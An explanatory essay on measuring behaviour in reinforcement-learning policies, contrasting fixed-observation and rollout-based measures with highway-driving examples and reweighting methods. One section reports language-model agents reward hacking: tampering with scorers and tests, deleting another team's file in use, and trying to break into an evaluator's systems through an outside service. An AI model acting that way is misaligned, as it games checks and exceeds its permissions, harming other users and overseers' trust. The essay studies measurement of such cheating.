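$$m(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is a collection of observations chosen in advance, and g turns the policy's action probabilities for one observation into a score. The measure is the average score over 𝒟. To measure tailgating, let 𝒟 contain only observations in which a car is close ahead, and let g be 1 − π(SLOWER|o). If 𝒟 has three observations and the driver's probabilities of SLOWER are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the measure is 0.4.

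The observations can come from another policy's rollouts or from stored training data, or someone can construct them by hand. Rachum and colleagues give these examples:

| Domain | Behaviour | What the measure averages over 𝒟 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Reciprocity | Probability of copying the opponent's last move |
| Driving | Tailgating | Probability of any action but SLOWER when a car is close ahead |
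| Language models | Sycophancy | Probability of the reply "You're right to push back" |
| Robotics | Jerkiness | Squared difference between the actions for two consecutive observations |
| Trading | Risk appetite | Size of the action, whether positive or negative |
| Recommenders | Popularity bias | Total probability of the k most popular items |

The robot and the trader choose actions from a continuous range, so their measures use the policy's mean action instead of action probabilities. One could measure the music recommender's fixation on *The Final Countdown* in the same way as popularity bias, by averaging the song's probability over a representative set of queries. A result of 0.1 would match the complaint that the song follows 10% of queries.

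Rachum and colleagues say that their examples range from 0, for a behaviour that never occurs, to 1, for its strongest possible form. This is true of the four examples that use probabilities, but jerkiness can exceed 1 unless one rescales it. For example, if a robot's action lies between −1 and 1, a jump from one extreme to the other scores 4. They call the 0-to-1 convention optional, and the definition does not require it.

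What makes these measures attractive is how easy they are to differentiate. The gradient of m is a list of numbers, one for each of the policy's parameters, showing how fast m would change if that parameter increased slightly. Because 𝒟 stays the same when the parameters θ change, the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_\theta m = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

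If g is differentiable, standard software can compute this gradient exactly by backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. Rachum and colleagues prefer measures of this form largely because one of the explanation methods they want to adapt requires such a gradient.

### Measures from the agent's own episodes

The other approach is to let the agent act and score what happens. A **rollout-based measure** is

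$$m(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\varphi(\tau)\big]$$

where τ is a trajectory that the policy produces and φ gives it a score. For tailgating, φ could be the share of timesteps in which a car is close ahead and the driver does not slow down. If φ is the return of the whole episode, m is the expected return.

The gradient is less obvious, because changing θ changes which trajectories occur. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each new state:

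$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ, so the others disappear:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\varphi(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\Big]$$

This is the calculation used in policy-gradient training, with φ in place of the return. One can estimate it from recorded episodes without knowing the rules that govern the traffic. φ doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a yes-or-no value, such as whether the car crashed.

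Estimating the derivative from rollouts is noisy, even in a very small case. Suppose a driver has a single decision to make, slows with probability 0.9, and has one parameter θ, the log-odds of slowing. The exact derivative of the probability of failing to slow is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The estimate from one rollout is −0.9 if the driver fails to slow, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the correct −0.09, but its standard deviation is 0.27, three times the size of the derivative. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes 900 rollouts. Backpropagation through a fixed-observation measure would give the exact derivative at once. Researchers can reduce the noise in rollout estimates but cannot eliminate it.

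| | Fixed-observation | Rollout-based |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pass through the network per observation | Whole episodes in the environment |
| Sampling error in m | None, if one averages over all of a finite 𝒟 | Falls with the square root of the number of episodes |
| Gradient | Exact, if g is differentiable | A noisy estimate, but φ can be anything |
| Effect of consequences | None | They change which situations arise, and φ can count them directly |

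The difference in computation can be large. With Farama's default settings, the simulator updates the vehicles' positions 15 times per decision, so one 40-second episode takes 600 updates of about fifty vehicles. The tailgating example with three observations takes only three passes through a small network.

### Two drivers and two rankings

The two approaches can also give different answers about which agent has the worse habit. Suppose driver A has a car close ahead in 20% of its timesteps, and in those it fails to slow with probability 0.1. Driver B has a car close ahead in 2% of its timesteps, and in those it fails to slow with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the fixed observations are typical of the close situations that both drivers meet.

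| | Driver A | Driver B | Worse driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of timesteps close to another car | 0.20 | 0.02 | |
| Probability of failing to slow when close | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Fixed-observation measure | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Rollout-based measure | 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | A |

Both rankings are correct. In a 40-timestep episode, A fails to slow behind a close car 0.8 times on average and B does so 0.4 times, so A tailgates more on this road. But B reacts worse when it does get close. In heavier traffic, where each driver had a car close ahead in 20% of timesteps, A's rollout-based measure would stay at 0.02 and B's would rise to 0.10. The rollout-based measure is therefore the better guide to behaviour on the present road, but the fixed-observation measure is better for predicting what happens if the traffic changes.

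The choice also affects what an explanation can find. Perhaps A is often close to other cars because it picks crowded lanes and drives fast in them. It makes those decisions before any car is close, so a collection of only close observations leaves them out. An explanation of A's fixed-observation score of 0.1 would therefore describe A's braking, although its choice of lane and speed may be a more important part of its tailgating.

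### Does the definition exclude consequences?

Rachum and colleagues emphasise that their definition does not depend on any consequence of the agent's actions, such as an accident. They say that one can calculate a behaviour measure without running the policy or sampling the environment's response. These claims are true of fixed-observation measures, but they do not follow from the definition, which allows *any* function from policies to numbers.

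The expected return is one such function. The definition assumes a Markov decision process, the formal description of a task, which includes the reward and the rule for how states change. Given that process, every policy has exactly one expected return and exactly one crash rate. Rachum and colleagues suggest viewing the expected return as a measure over policies, and they say that the performance metrics in a 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, on checking reward functions for autonomous driving, "can be viewed as behavior measures".

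A measure can use information about consequences that isn't in the policy, because that information can be part of the function m, just as a tax formula can contain an exchange rate even though its only input is a person's income. They overlook this when they argue that a measure can use only action probabilities because a policy consists of nothing else.

Changing the traffic while keeping the policy the same distinguishes these measures. A fixed-observation score stays the same, while a crash rate changes. The rollout-based tailgating score also changes, even though it counts only the driver's own actions, because the driver now meets close cars more or less often. So the environment always has some influence on a rollout-based measure, even one that doesn't measure outcomes.

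It seems better to keep the broad definition and state which family each measure belongs to than to narrow the definition to fixed-observation measures. Narrowing it would resolve the tension and keep accidents out, but it would also exclude the most natural way to measure how much an agent tailgates. The claims that measures need little computation, have zero sampling error and are easy to differentiate apply only to fixed-observation measures.

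A related claim is that the definition satisfies all four properties of behaviour. It does not guarantee any of them, as these functions show:

| Function of the policy | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| 7 for every policy | Action-based |
| The probability of FASTER for one observation that will never come up again | Recurring |
| 1 if the driver fails to slow in more than half of close observations, otherwise 0 | Graded |
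| Expected return | Scoped |

The third function also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based method could not use it. Rachum and colleagues are more careful about scope and say only that the definition *allows* a behaviour to depend on part of the observations and actions. The same wording would suit the other three properties. The definition provides a format for stating a behaviour, but whoever proposes a measure still has to argue that it captures a habit. Even a good argument can fail, because a measure with all four properties may still track the wrong thing.

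### A collision measure for the highway

Rachum and colleagues built one measure in full. It uses the highway task, which they rewrote because the original simulator is not differentiable. Their version consists of matrix operations in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing that can also calculate derivatives. The *HighJax* package includes a viewer called Octane, in which a user can browse recorded episodes, select moments and actions, and save them as a behaviour.

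Being able to differentiate through the simulator is of limited help in avoiding the noise in rollout-based gradients, because the driver chooses among five discrete actions. A small change in its parameters changes the probability of choosing FASTER but not the action itself, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the choice. A measure computed on fixed observations needs a differentiable policy but no simulator. For the measure below, the main benefits of the rewrite are speed and the viewer.

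The behaviour they chose is the tendency behind the late rise in collisions, when the trained driver began to speed up. They picked six observations from the training run. In two of them the driver had chosen LEFT, in two RIGHT and in two FASTER, and each time it crashed two timesteps later. One of the FASTER observations is the matrix shown at the start, with a car a short way ahead in the same lane. The collision measure is the average probability of repeating those choices:

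$$m_c(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}^L}[\pi(\text{LEFT}\mid o)] + \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}^R}[\pi(\text{RIGHT}\mid o)] + \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}^F}[\pi(\text{FASTER}\mid o)]\Big)$$

Each 𝒟 holds the two observations for its action. Suppose a driver gives LEFT probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 in its two observations, RIGHT 0.1 and 0.3, and FASTER 0.6 and 0.8. The three averages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and their mean, m_c, is 0.4. A driver that picks among the five actions at random scores 0.2, so a score of 0.2 is not evidence that a driver favours dangerous moves.

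The score m_c depends only on what the policy would do in the six situations. A past crash determined which observations it uses, but m_c does not count collisions, despite its name. Rachum and colleagues could therefore calculate it throughout training without running extra episodes.

The observation matrices suggest that the link between action and crash is less direct in some cases than in others. In both LEFT observations, a much slower car is just ahead in the next lane, so moving left is plainly dangerous. In the RIGHT observations, the next lane to the right is clear for some distance. Judging by the gaps and relative speeds, the driver would take more than three times as long to reach the car in that lane as to reach the car in either LEFT observation. The car it could reach in time is two lanes over, so the crash probably followed a second move to the right. If so, the probability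 of the first move captures only part of what went wrong.

Rachum and colleagues describe the six observations as cherry-picked and the measure as a proof of concept, one of many overlapping ways to express the behaviour. They did not explain why m_c takes the values it does. In an April 2026 newsletter, Rachum wrote that the paper fell short of what he wanted because it was "only a problem formulation without a solution".

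### How often language-model agents cheat

Rollout-based measures are already used outside this line of work, though not by that name. A prominent example is the evaluation of agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by writing text, running commands and editing files. Such an agent's observation is everything it has read and done so far, and its action is what it writes next. Evaluators want to know how often these agents cheat (known as reward hacking), for example by tampering with the program that scores their work.

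Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI-safety company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios. In the notation above, φ is 1 for a run with cheating and 0 for a run without, and

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\text{scenario }k}\big[\varphi(\tau)\big]$$

The score was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using.

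A fixed-observation measure could not easily replace this. The sycophancy example in the earlier table tracks the probability of one exact phrase, but an agent can carry out the same cheat with countless different commands, and its total probability of cheating is the sum of the probabilities of all those commands. Running the agent and examining the result avoids having to calculate that sum.

Measuring how often an agent cheats requires someone, or something, to decide whether each run contains cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three ways to do this on programming problems where agents could easily cheat. They ran the finished code on extra tests that the agent had not seen, asked a language model to judge the run, and checked whether the agent had edited the test files. An edited test file is direct evidence of an action, whereas failing the hidden tests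 is an outcome that an honest programmer's bug can also cause. They found the language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases and gained very little from the hidden tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used a language model as its judge, on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the attempt works. In one case the task was accidentally impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, so the run would have scored zero on a measure of harm, but it shows a tendency that a behaviour measure should record. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the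 judge may miss some cases.

These scores have sampling error, which fixed-observation measures avoid. In *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on AISI's results, 茄子 (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). If the runs are independent, the standard error of the first figure is about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two models, so the counts do not establish which of them cheats more. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, at 7.8%, assuming a similar number of runs. Gray Swan's figures are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%.

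More runs would reduce that error, but the measured rate would still depend on the agents' circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

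The models were not retrained between these conditions, so each policy was the same function from observations to actions, and only the observations differed. A cheating rate of 33% or 94% therefore depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its policy, just as driver B's low tailgating score depended partly on the traffic.

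## When a behaviour measure gives the wrong answer

A behaviour measure can be a valid function of the policy and still mislead, because somebody has to choose its formula and observations. Some mistakes are visible in the formula, but others appear only when someone applies the measure to a new policy. Rachum and colleagues describe three of the second kind, using overtaking as an example. They outline remedies for all three but have not tried any of them on a behaviour measure.

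### Formulas that miss the habit

The tailgating measure averages 1 − π(SLOWER|o) over observations with a car close ahead. Suppose one driver responds to a close car with FASTER 90% of the time, another moves into an empty lane with LEFT 90% of the time, and both otherwise choose SLOWER. Both score 0.9, but only the first is tailgating. The measure also penalises a driver whose target speed is already at the minimum of 20 metres per second. SLOWER has no effect there, but a driver that chooses IDLE scores as badly as one that speeds up.

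One could count only the FASTER and IDLE actions, and only in observations where the gap is shrinking. That deals with most of these cases, but it misses tailgating that results from changing lanes just behind another car.

The sycophancy measure for language models is too narrow. It averages the probability of the reply "You're right to push back", so a model that writes "Good catch, I was wrong" after every objection scores close to zero. The score also depends on the length of the reply being measured, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has probability 0.8, this five-word reply has probability 0.33, while a ten-word apology has only 0.11. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so 𝒟 should contain only prompts where the user's objection is mistaken. A judge could catch other phrasings by classifying sampled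 replies, as in the cheating evaluations.

The collision measure's weakness is that it uses six hand-picked observations to represent all collisions. The ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane in four of them and the leftmost in two, so none shows a crash from a middle lane, where there can be cars on both sides. The set also has no crashes after IDLE or SLOWER, although keeping the same speed might also have caused a crash in one of the FASTER observations, where the car ahead is about a fifth slower than the ego vehicle. Each observation counts for a sixth of the score, so a driver that switched from never to always choosing LEFT in just one of them would raise its score by 0.17.

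### Changing lane at 10 metres or at 20

The first overtaking problem is that drivers can carry out the same behaviour in different ways. One driver might move left when the car ahead is 20 metres away, and another might wait until it is 10 metres away. People would say that both overtake. But if the measure is π(LEFT|o) for an observation at 20 metres, the second driver gets a misleadingly low score.

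Adding more distances and averaging does not fix this. Suppose the observations are at 40, 30, 20 and 10 metres, and each driver gives LEFT a probability of 0.9 at its preferred distance and 0.05 at the others. Both now average 0.26, which is fair between them but far too low for drivers that nearly always overtake. It makes more sense to calculate the chance that the driver moves left at some point during the approach:

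$$m(\pi) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \pi(\text{LEFT}\mid o_i)\big)$$

Both drivers score 0.91 on this measure, which is still easy to differentiate. However, the measure assumes that every approach passes through these four observations in turn, with one decision at each, so it contains a small, crude model of the traffic.

Rachum and colleagues suggest using an **embedding**, a learned function that converts each observation into a vector so that equivalent situations end up close together. The person defining the behaviour could then supply one example and include everything near it. One of the methods they cite, in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), trains the embedding so that distances match a *bisimulation metric*. Two states are close under this metric if they bring similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close:

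$$d(s_i,s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\,W\big(P_i, P_j\big)$$

P_i is the distribution of states that can follow s_i. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

A bisimulation metric groups situations by reward and by what happens next, which may not be what matters for the habit being measured. A driver that follows another car at 5 metres without crashing earns the same reward as one that follows at 50 metres in the same lane at the same speed. If crashes are rare, the metric could place these two situations close together, even though a tailgating measure has to distinguish them. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related weakness, which is that the conventional metric cannot represent some distinct situations. It also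 criticises the metric's reliance on weights fixed in advance for the reward difference and the difference in later states.

The *policy similarity metric* in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares states by how similar the behaviour in them is, which seems better suited to overtaking. Either metric requires training another network and checking its groupings. Grouping also doesn't solve the averaging problem, because a driver that moves left at only one distance still scores low on average across the group.

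The other suggestion is to score whole trajectories, so that a completed overtake counts wherever it begins. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Quality-Similar Diversity via Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, with scores such as the ratio of left to right moves in an episode of Ms. Pac-Man. They estimate the gradient from rollouts and reduce the noise with a second network, which predicts the episode's final score from what has happened so far. The predictor needs the whole history, which can exceed 10,000 timesteps in an Atari game, because such a score is not a sum of per-timestep amounts. Scoring whole trajectories removes the dependence on the distance at which a driver changes lane, but it makes the measure rollout-based.

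### Situations the agent never meets

The more serious problem is that a policy gives action probabilities for every observation, including those it never encounters. Suppose a cautious driver always stays at least 50 metres behind the car ahead. Training never gave it feedback on what to do at 5 metres, so its probability of SLOWER there could be anything. If that probability happens to be 0.2, the tailgating measure is 0.8, and a driver that never tailgates looks like a severe tailgater. The score does correctly describe what the driver would do if something put it 5 metres behind another car. But the driver has no tailgating habit to explain, and a search for the origin of the 0.8 would only be tracing an accident of training.

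Separately trained agents can meet very different situations. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four simulated robot tasks. They then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run. Humanoid agents trained with PPO fell in 3.9% of normal runs, but in 81.6% of the runs they took over from other PPO agents. A plot of the states that six Humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm.

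The size of the problem depends on the task. On Ant, which has four legs and is hard to tip over, PPO agents that took over from other PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time. The highway may be closer to Ant in this respect, because random traffic exposes each driver to a wide range of situations, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Observations constructed by hand may also be impossible. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish between states an agent meets under its own policy, states only other policies reach, and states no policy can reach. They trained an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid, and then started it with one segment already filled in, which never happens in the game. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change, if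 anything, made the task easier.

Action choices can also be unstable during training. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest predicted return, and according to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single update typically changes that choice in about 10% of all states in Atari games. PPO policies assign probabilities to actions and should change more smoothly, but a measure based on a handful of observations could still fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the habit.

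### Reweighting the observations

One remedy is to weight each observation by how often the policy would meet it. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, start from the share of its time that a policy spends in each state s taking each action a, with later timesteps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

If the stored data have the distribution d^𝒟, the weight is the **density ratio**

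$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

and for any score c(s,a), the weighted average over the data equals the average over the policy's own experience:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal D}}[\,w\,c\,] = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\,c\,]$$

A situation that the policy never meets gets a weight of zero, so its arbitrary choices there no longer matter.

A road with only two states, FAR and CLOSE, shows how this works. Suppose FASTER always leads to CLOSE and SLOWER always leads to FAR. The driver starts in FAR and chooses FASTER with probability 0.25 when far and 0.5 when close. With γ = 0.8, the share of its time spent in CLOSE must satisfy

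$$d(\text{CLOSE}) = 0.8\,\big[0.25\,d(\text{FAR}) + 0.5\,d(\text{CLOSE})\big]$$

and since the two shares add up to 1, d(CLOSE) is 0.25. Let the stored data contain equal numbers of both states, and let the score be the probability of pressing FASTER while close.

| | FAR | CLOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stored data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the driver's own time | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |
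| Score | 0 | 0.5 |

The unweighted average is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is correct, because the driver spends a quarter of its time close and presses FASTER in half of that time. Dividing 0.125 by the share of time spent close, 0.25, gives 0.5, which measures only how the driver reacts when close. For the cautious driver, this calculation would divide zero by zero, so the measure would have no value, which is better than a misleading 0.8.

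On a real road nobody knows d^π, so the weights have to come from data. An older method multiplies the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities along the whole trajectory, but these products get out of hand. If each of 40 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the trajectory's weight is about 1,470. DualDICE avoids such products by fitting a function ν for which

$$\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')] = w(s,a)$$

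where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would choose there. Fitting ν requires recorded transitions, some starting states and the policy itself, but not the policy that collected the data. Nachum and colleagues used the weights to estimate average reward on two control tasks and got good, stable results, which improved when the data came from a policy more like the one under evaluation.

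Discounting is awkward for measuring a habit because later instances count for less. With γ = 0.95, tailgating at timestep 30 counts for about a fifth as much as at the start. *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to the undiscounted case and reports that DualDICE becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. Without discounting, setting all the weights to zero also satisfies the basic equation, so GenDICE adds a penalty that pushes the average weight towards 1. *GradientDICE* (2020) gives a small example in which, even with this penalty, GenDICE's gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero, so an optimiser that reached that point would stop there.

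Reweighting methods cannot make up for missing data. DualDICE assumes that every state and action that occurs under the policy also appears in the data. If the data contain no close cars, reweighting cannot show how a driver responds to them.

### Why reweighting removes the simple gradient

Fixed-observation measures have a simple gradient because 𝒟 does not change with the policy. Weights that follow the policy's own experience do change with it, so the product rule adds a second term:

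$$\nabla_\theta m = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta g\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[g\,\nabla_\theta w\big]$$

Backpropagation through the policy gives only the first term. One might hope to treat the weights as constants and ignore the second, but on the two-state road this gives the wrong answer:

| Probability that changes | Slope with the weights held constant | True slope |
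|---|---|---|
| FASTER when far | 0 | 0.375 |
| FASTER when close | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The driver gets close to other cars because of what it chooses when far from them, and that choice affects the measure as strongly as its choice when close. Holding the weights constant removes this effect from the gradient, so an explanation based on that gradient would miss all the training that taught the driver to approach other cars.

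DualDICE does not provide the missing term directly. The policy's own choices appear in the equation for ν, so the weights are out of date as soon as the policy changes. The standard solution is the policy-gradient calculation for rollout-based measures. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to behaviours that are sums of a score c over timesteps. Written with the policy's own distribution d^π, the gradient is

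$$\nabla_\theta J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here J_c is the expected discounted sum of the scores, and Q_c(s,a) is how much of the behaviour to expect from now on if the agent takes action a in state s. Pressing FASTER when far from the car ahead has a high Q_c because it leads to tailgating later. Hedayatian and colleagues train one network per agent to estimate such quantities for all the behaviours at once, and have tested the algorithm on robot tasks, Atari games and language models. So the gradient is available, but only as an estimate from rollouts.

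Rachum and colleagues describe density ratios as a way to reweight measures to "a common reference distribution". But a fixed-observation measure already uses the same distribution for every policy, which causes the problem of unvisited situations. The ratio they cite solves that problem by giving each policy its own distribution, but this loses some of the advantages they claim for behaviour measures, including easy differentiation.

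They also suggest distributionally robust evaluation, which keeps the fixed observations but reports a range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value of the measure across all distributions within some distance of 𝒟. For example, if three observations score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, each with a weight of one third, and each weight may move by up to 0.1, the measure lies between 0.34 and 0.46. The range shows how much the result depends on the mix of observations, but somebody has to choose the permitted distance, and a large distance can make the range too wide to be useful. Changing the weights also cannot add a situation absent from 𝒟 or correct an arbitrary action probability.

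### Behaviours that take several steps

Overtaking usually means moving left, speeding up and moving back to the right. A measure has to combine the probabilities of these steps, and averaging them can hide a missing step. Suppose one driver has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for the three steps, and another has 0.6 for each. Both average 0.6, but the first driver never returns to its lane. Multiplying the probabilities gives more sensible scores of 0 for the first driver and 0.22 for the second. But the product still relies on three observations chosen in advance, and the situation after a real lane change may look quite different from the one chosen.

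Rachum and colleagues propose describing such behaviours with **options**, which are actions that last several timesteps. As *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) explains, an option consists of the states in which it can start, a condition for ending, and a policy for getting there. "Move into the left lane" could be one option and "get past the other car" another. Temporal logic then puts them in order. With F for "eventually", as in *ASQ-IT*, and ∧ for "and", an overtake is

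$$F\big(\text{in left lane} \wedge F(\text{past the car} \wedge F\ \text{back in right lane})\big)$$

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) converts formulas like this into an automaton that tracks which steps remain. It trains one option for each subgoal, then a higher-level policy that chooses among the options. When the task changes, the agent can reuse its options and needs only 10 to 50 retraining steps.

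Araki and colleagues aim to train agents to follow rules, and a highway driver trained with PPO has no options to examine. One could still run the automaton on the driver's trajectories. The formula is either true or false of each trajectory, so this would give a rollout-based measure, the share of episodes that contain an overtake. People also have to define every condition by hand, and "past the car" must refer to the same car throughout. Araki and colleagues allow only one state per subgoal, but a car can be back in the right-hand lane in countless states.

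An algorithm might discover the steps instead. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *PRISE*, use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that language models use to divide text into common chunks. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. Suppose a driver's actions, using initials, are

L F R I I L F R S L F R

The pair L F occurs three times, so the algorithm replaces it with X. It then replaces X R, which also occurs three times, with Y, leaving Y I I Y S Y. The algorithm has now found the three-step manoeuvre L F R and counted its occurrences. Highway actions are already separate symbols, but a robot's movements are continuous, so PRISE first learns to convert them into codes.

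Zheng and colleagues tested the method on robot arms learning from demonstrations. On eight new tasks with five demonstrations each, it improved the average success rate by 9.2% over the best alternative. Performance dropped sharply when the original training data had fewer than 30 demonstrations per task. Zheng and colleagues also note that long or rare patterns may fit only the training data, and that the merging step ignores the state.

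Measuring behaviour this way has significant drawbacks. The pattern Y is the same whether or not there was a car to overtake, and a driver that pauses between steps produces a different pattern, L I F R. A dangerous manoeuvre that occurs in 1% of episodes may be too rare for the algorithm to merge. Somebody also has to work out that Y means overtaking.

### Checking a measure before explaining it

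Every remedy has drawbacks, so it is worth checking whether a simple measure is good enough. One way is to define the same behaviour in several ways and compare the results. Tailgating, for example, could be measured by the probability of FASTER or IDLE when the gap is shrinking, by the share of timesteps spent within 10 metres of the car ahead, and by the average gap in seconds. If all three rank a set of drivers in the same order, the exact formula probably matters little. If they disagree, looking at the drivers whose rank changes should reveal what each formula leaves out.

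Another check is to test the measure on observations that were not used to build it. If the collision measure was built from six moments in one training run, one could collect crashes from a second run and see whether the driver's average probability of the fatal action is similar there. Witty and colleagues suggest finding unfamiliar but reachable situations in another agent's trajectories, recordings of human players, and the agent's own runs after a few random actions. The choice of states does not always matter much. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* represents each policy by its actions in 20 randomly chosen states, and changing the number of states or how they were chosen had minimal impact on how well the agents learned. But those experiments used the states to make a group of agents more varied, which may require less precision than measuring one habit.

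The most informative check is to compare the measure with rollouts. One can save the policy at, say, 20 points during training, calculate the fixed-observation score for each, and run each for enough episodes to count how often the behaviour occurs. If the score and the count rise and fall together, the score and its exact gradient are a reasonable substitute for the slower rollout count within that training run. It also helps to record how often each policy meets situations like the chosen observations. If a policy almost never does, its score is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, however precisely one can calculate it.

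## Turning "why this and not that?" into a question about a measure

Once a measure tracks a habit well enough, one can ask why its value is high. People usually want to know why an agent does one thing rather than another. The owner of the limping robot wants to know why it limps rather than walks straight, and someone watching the highway driver may ask why it speeds up behind another car rather than slowing down. Rachum and colleagues build this comparison into the measure by subtracting one probability from another.

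### Fact, foil and the difference between them

They use a barn fire to show why the comparison matters. If a barn's owner asks "why did my barn catch fire?", the answer "because it had oxygen in it" is correct but useless. The owner wants to know why this barn burned while the buildings around it did not, and those buildings had oxygen too. A lit cigarette in a pile of hay is a better answer, because only the barn that burned had one. The fire in this barn is the fact, and a fire in one of the other buildings is the foil.

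The philosopher Peter Lipton called this requirement the **Difference Condition**. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of what happened instead of Q. The same cause can therefore explain a fact against one foil but not against another. *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, but it doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. A failure to store enough food might explain that.

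Lipton also explains why a foil is useful in practice. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner gets a complete list of the causes. Many of them are also causes of the engine running at all, so removing one might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault. Similarly, the speed reward may be one cause of tailgating, but removing it could produce a driver that stays at the minimum speed.

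AI researchers took up this idea largely through Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey of more than 250 social science publications. Miller's first major finding is that people ask for explanations relative to a foil, even when they don't mention it. They tend to ask about events that surprise them, and the foil is what they expected. For example, "why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first, since she could equally have turned on the air conditioning for that reason.

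Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some questions have no foil because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. Miller also warns that it can be hard to work out which foil somebody has in mind. The user of a contrastive measure at least has to write the foil down.

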